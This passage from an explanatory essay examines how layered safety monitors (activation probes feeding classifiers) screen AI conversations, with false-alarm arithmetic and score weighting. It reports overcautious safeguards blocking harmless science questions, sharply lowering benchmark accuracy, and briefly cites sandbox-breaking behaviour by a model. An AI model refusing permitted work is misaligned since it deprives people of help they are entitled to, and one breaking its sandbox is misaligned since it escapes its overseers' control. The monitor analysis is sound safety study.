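These false alarms matter less if an alarm only triggers a closer check. The original system in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) used separate language models to check conversations, which increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. In the newer system, the probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In a month-long test on real traffic, during which the system did not act on its results, the probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

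Out of 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 would reach the larger classifier and 50 would end in refusal, so more than 99% of the probe's alarms would not lead to a refusal. This is acceptable in a first filter, which is meant to miss very little while sparing the larger classifier most of the traffic. Such a filter can even detect topic alone. Cunningham and colleagues note that the first tier of OpenAI's system for GPT-5 is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about biology.

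Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 conversations concern biology and 10 of those seek help with a weapon. A perfect biology filter would catch all 10 and keep 95% of conversations from reaching the larger classifier, but only 1 in 500 of the conversations it flagged would be a real threat. The larger classifier would then have to find the 10 among other biology conversations, so its false-positive rate on ordinary traffic would no longer be the relevant figure. If it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless biology conversations, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with short security prompts, it would flag about 700 of them. Most real biology questions are probably easier to classify than those test prompts, but the example shows why the second stage also needs hard negatives.

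The probe's influence doesn't always end with the first stage. Anthropic's final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

because the two make fairly different mistakes and do better together. If the threshold were 0 and the probe gave a harmless virology question a score of 4, the classifier would have to score it below −4.9 to prevent a refusal. Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement, which trusts the probe when its score is very low or very high and consults Gemini only in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, this gave a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty is large. A harmless prompt with a very high score would never get a second opinion.

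### What an alarm says about intent

Schwarz's point that a prompt can't prove the user's authorisation also applies to monitors in use. Anthropic acknowledges the problem for penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, and handles part of it outside the classifier by letting organisations that pass a verification process use Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as the more restricted Fable 5.2.

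An alarm may also reflect policy more than a mistake. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and that this safety margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when the safeguards intervened. He, Sel and colleagues had used questions from the same benchmark as examples of harmless text.

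Anthropic has since reduced such blocks. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that after Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it, about 85% fewer requests were diverted to another model in testing. Questions about virology and toxicology are still diverted. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

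These reductions don't show whether the classifiers rely less on vocabulary, because new rules about what to allow, a smaller safety margin or better use of context would each reduce the number of blocks. To tell these causes apart, Anthropic could run the old and new classifiers on the same harmless technical requests, with thresholds set so that both catch the same share of harmful requests.
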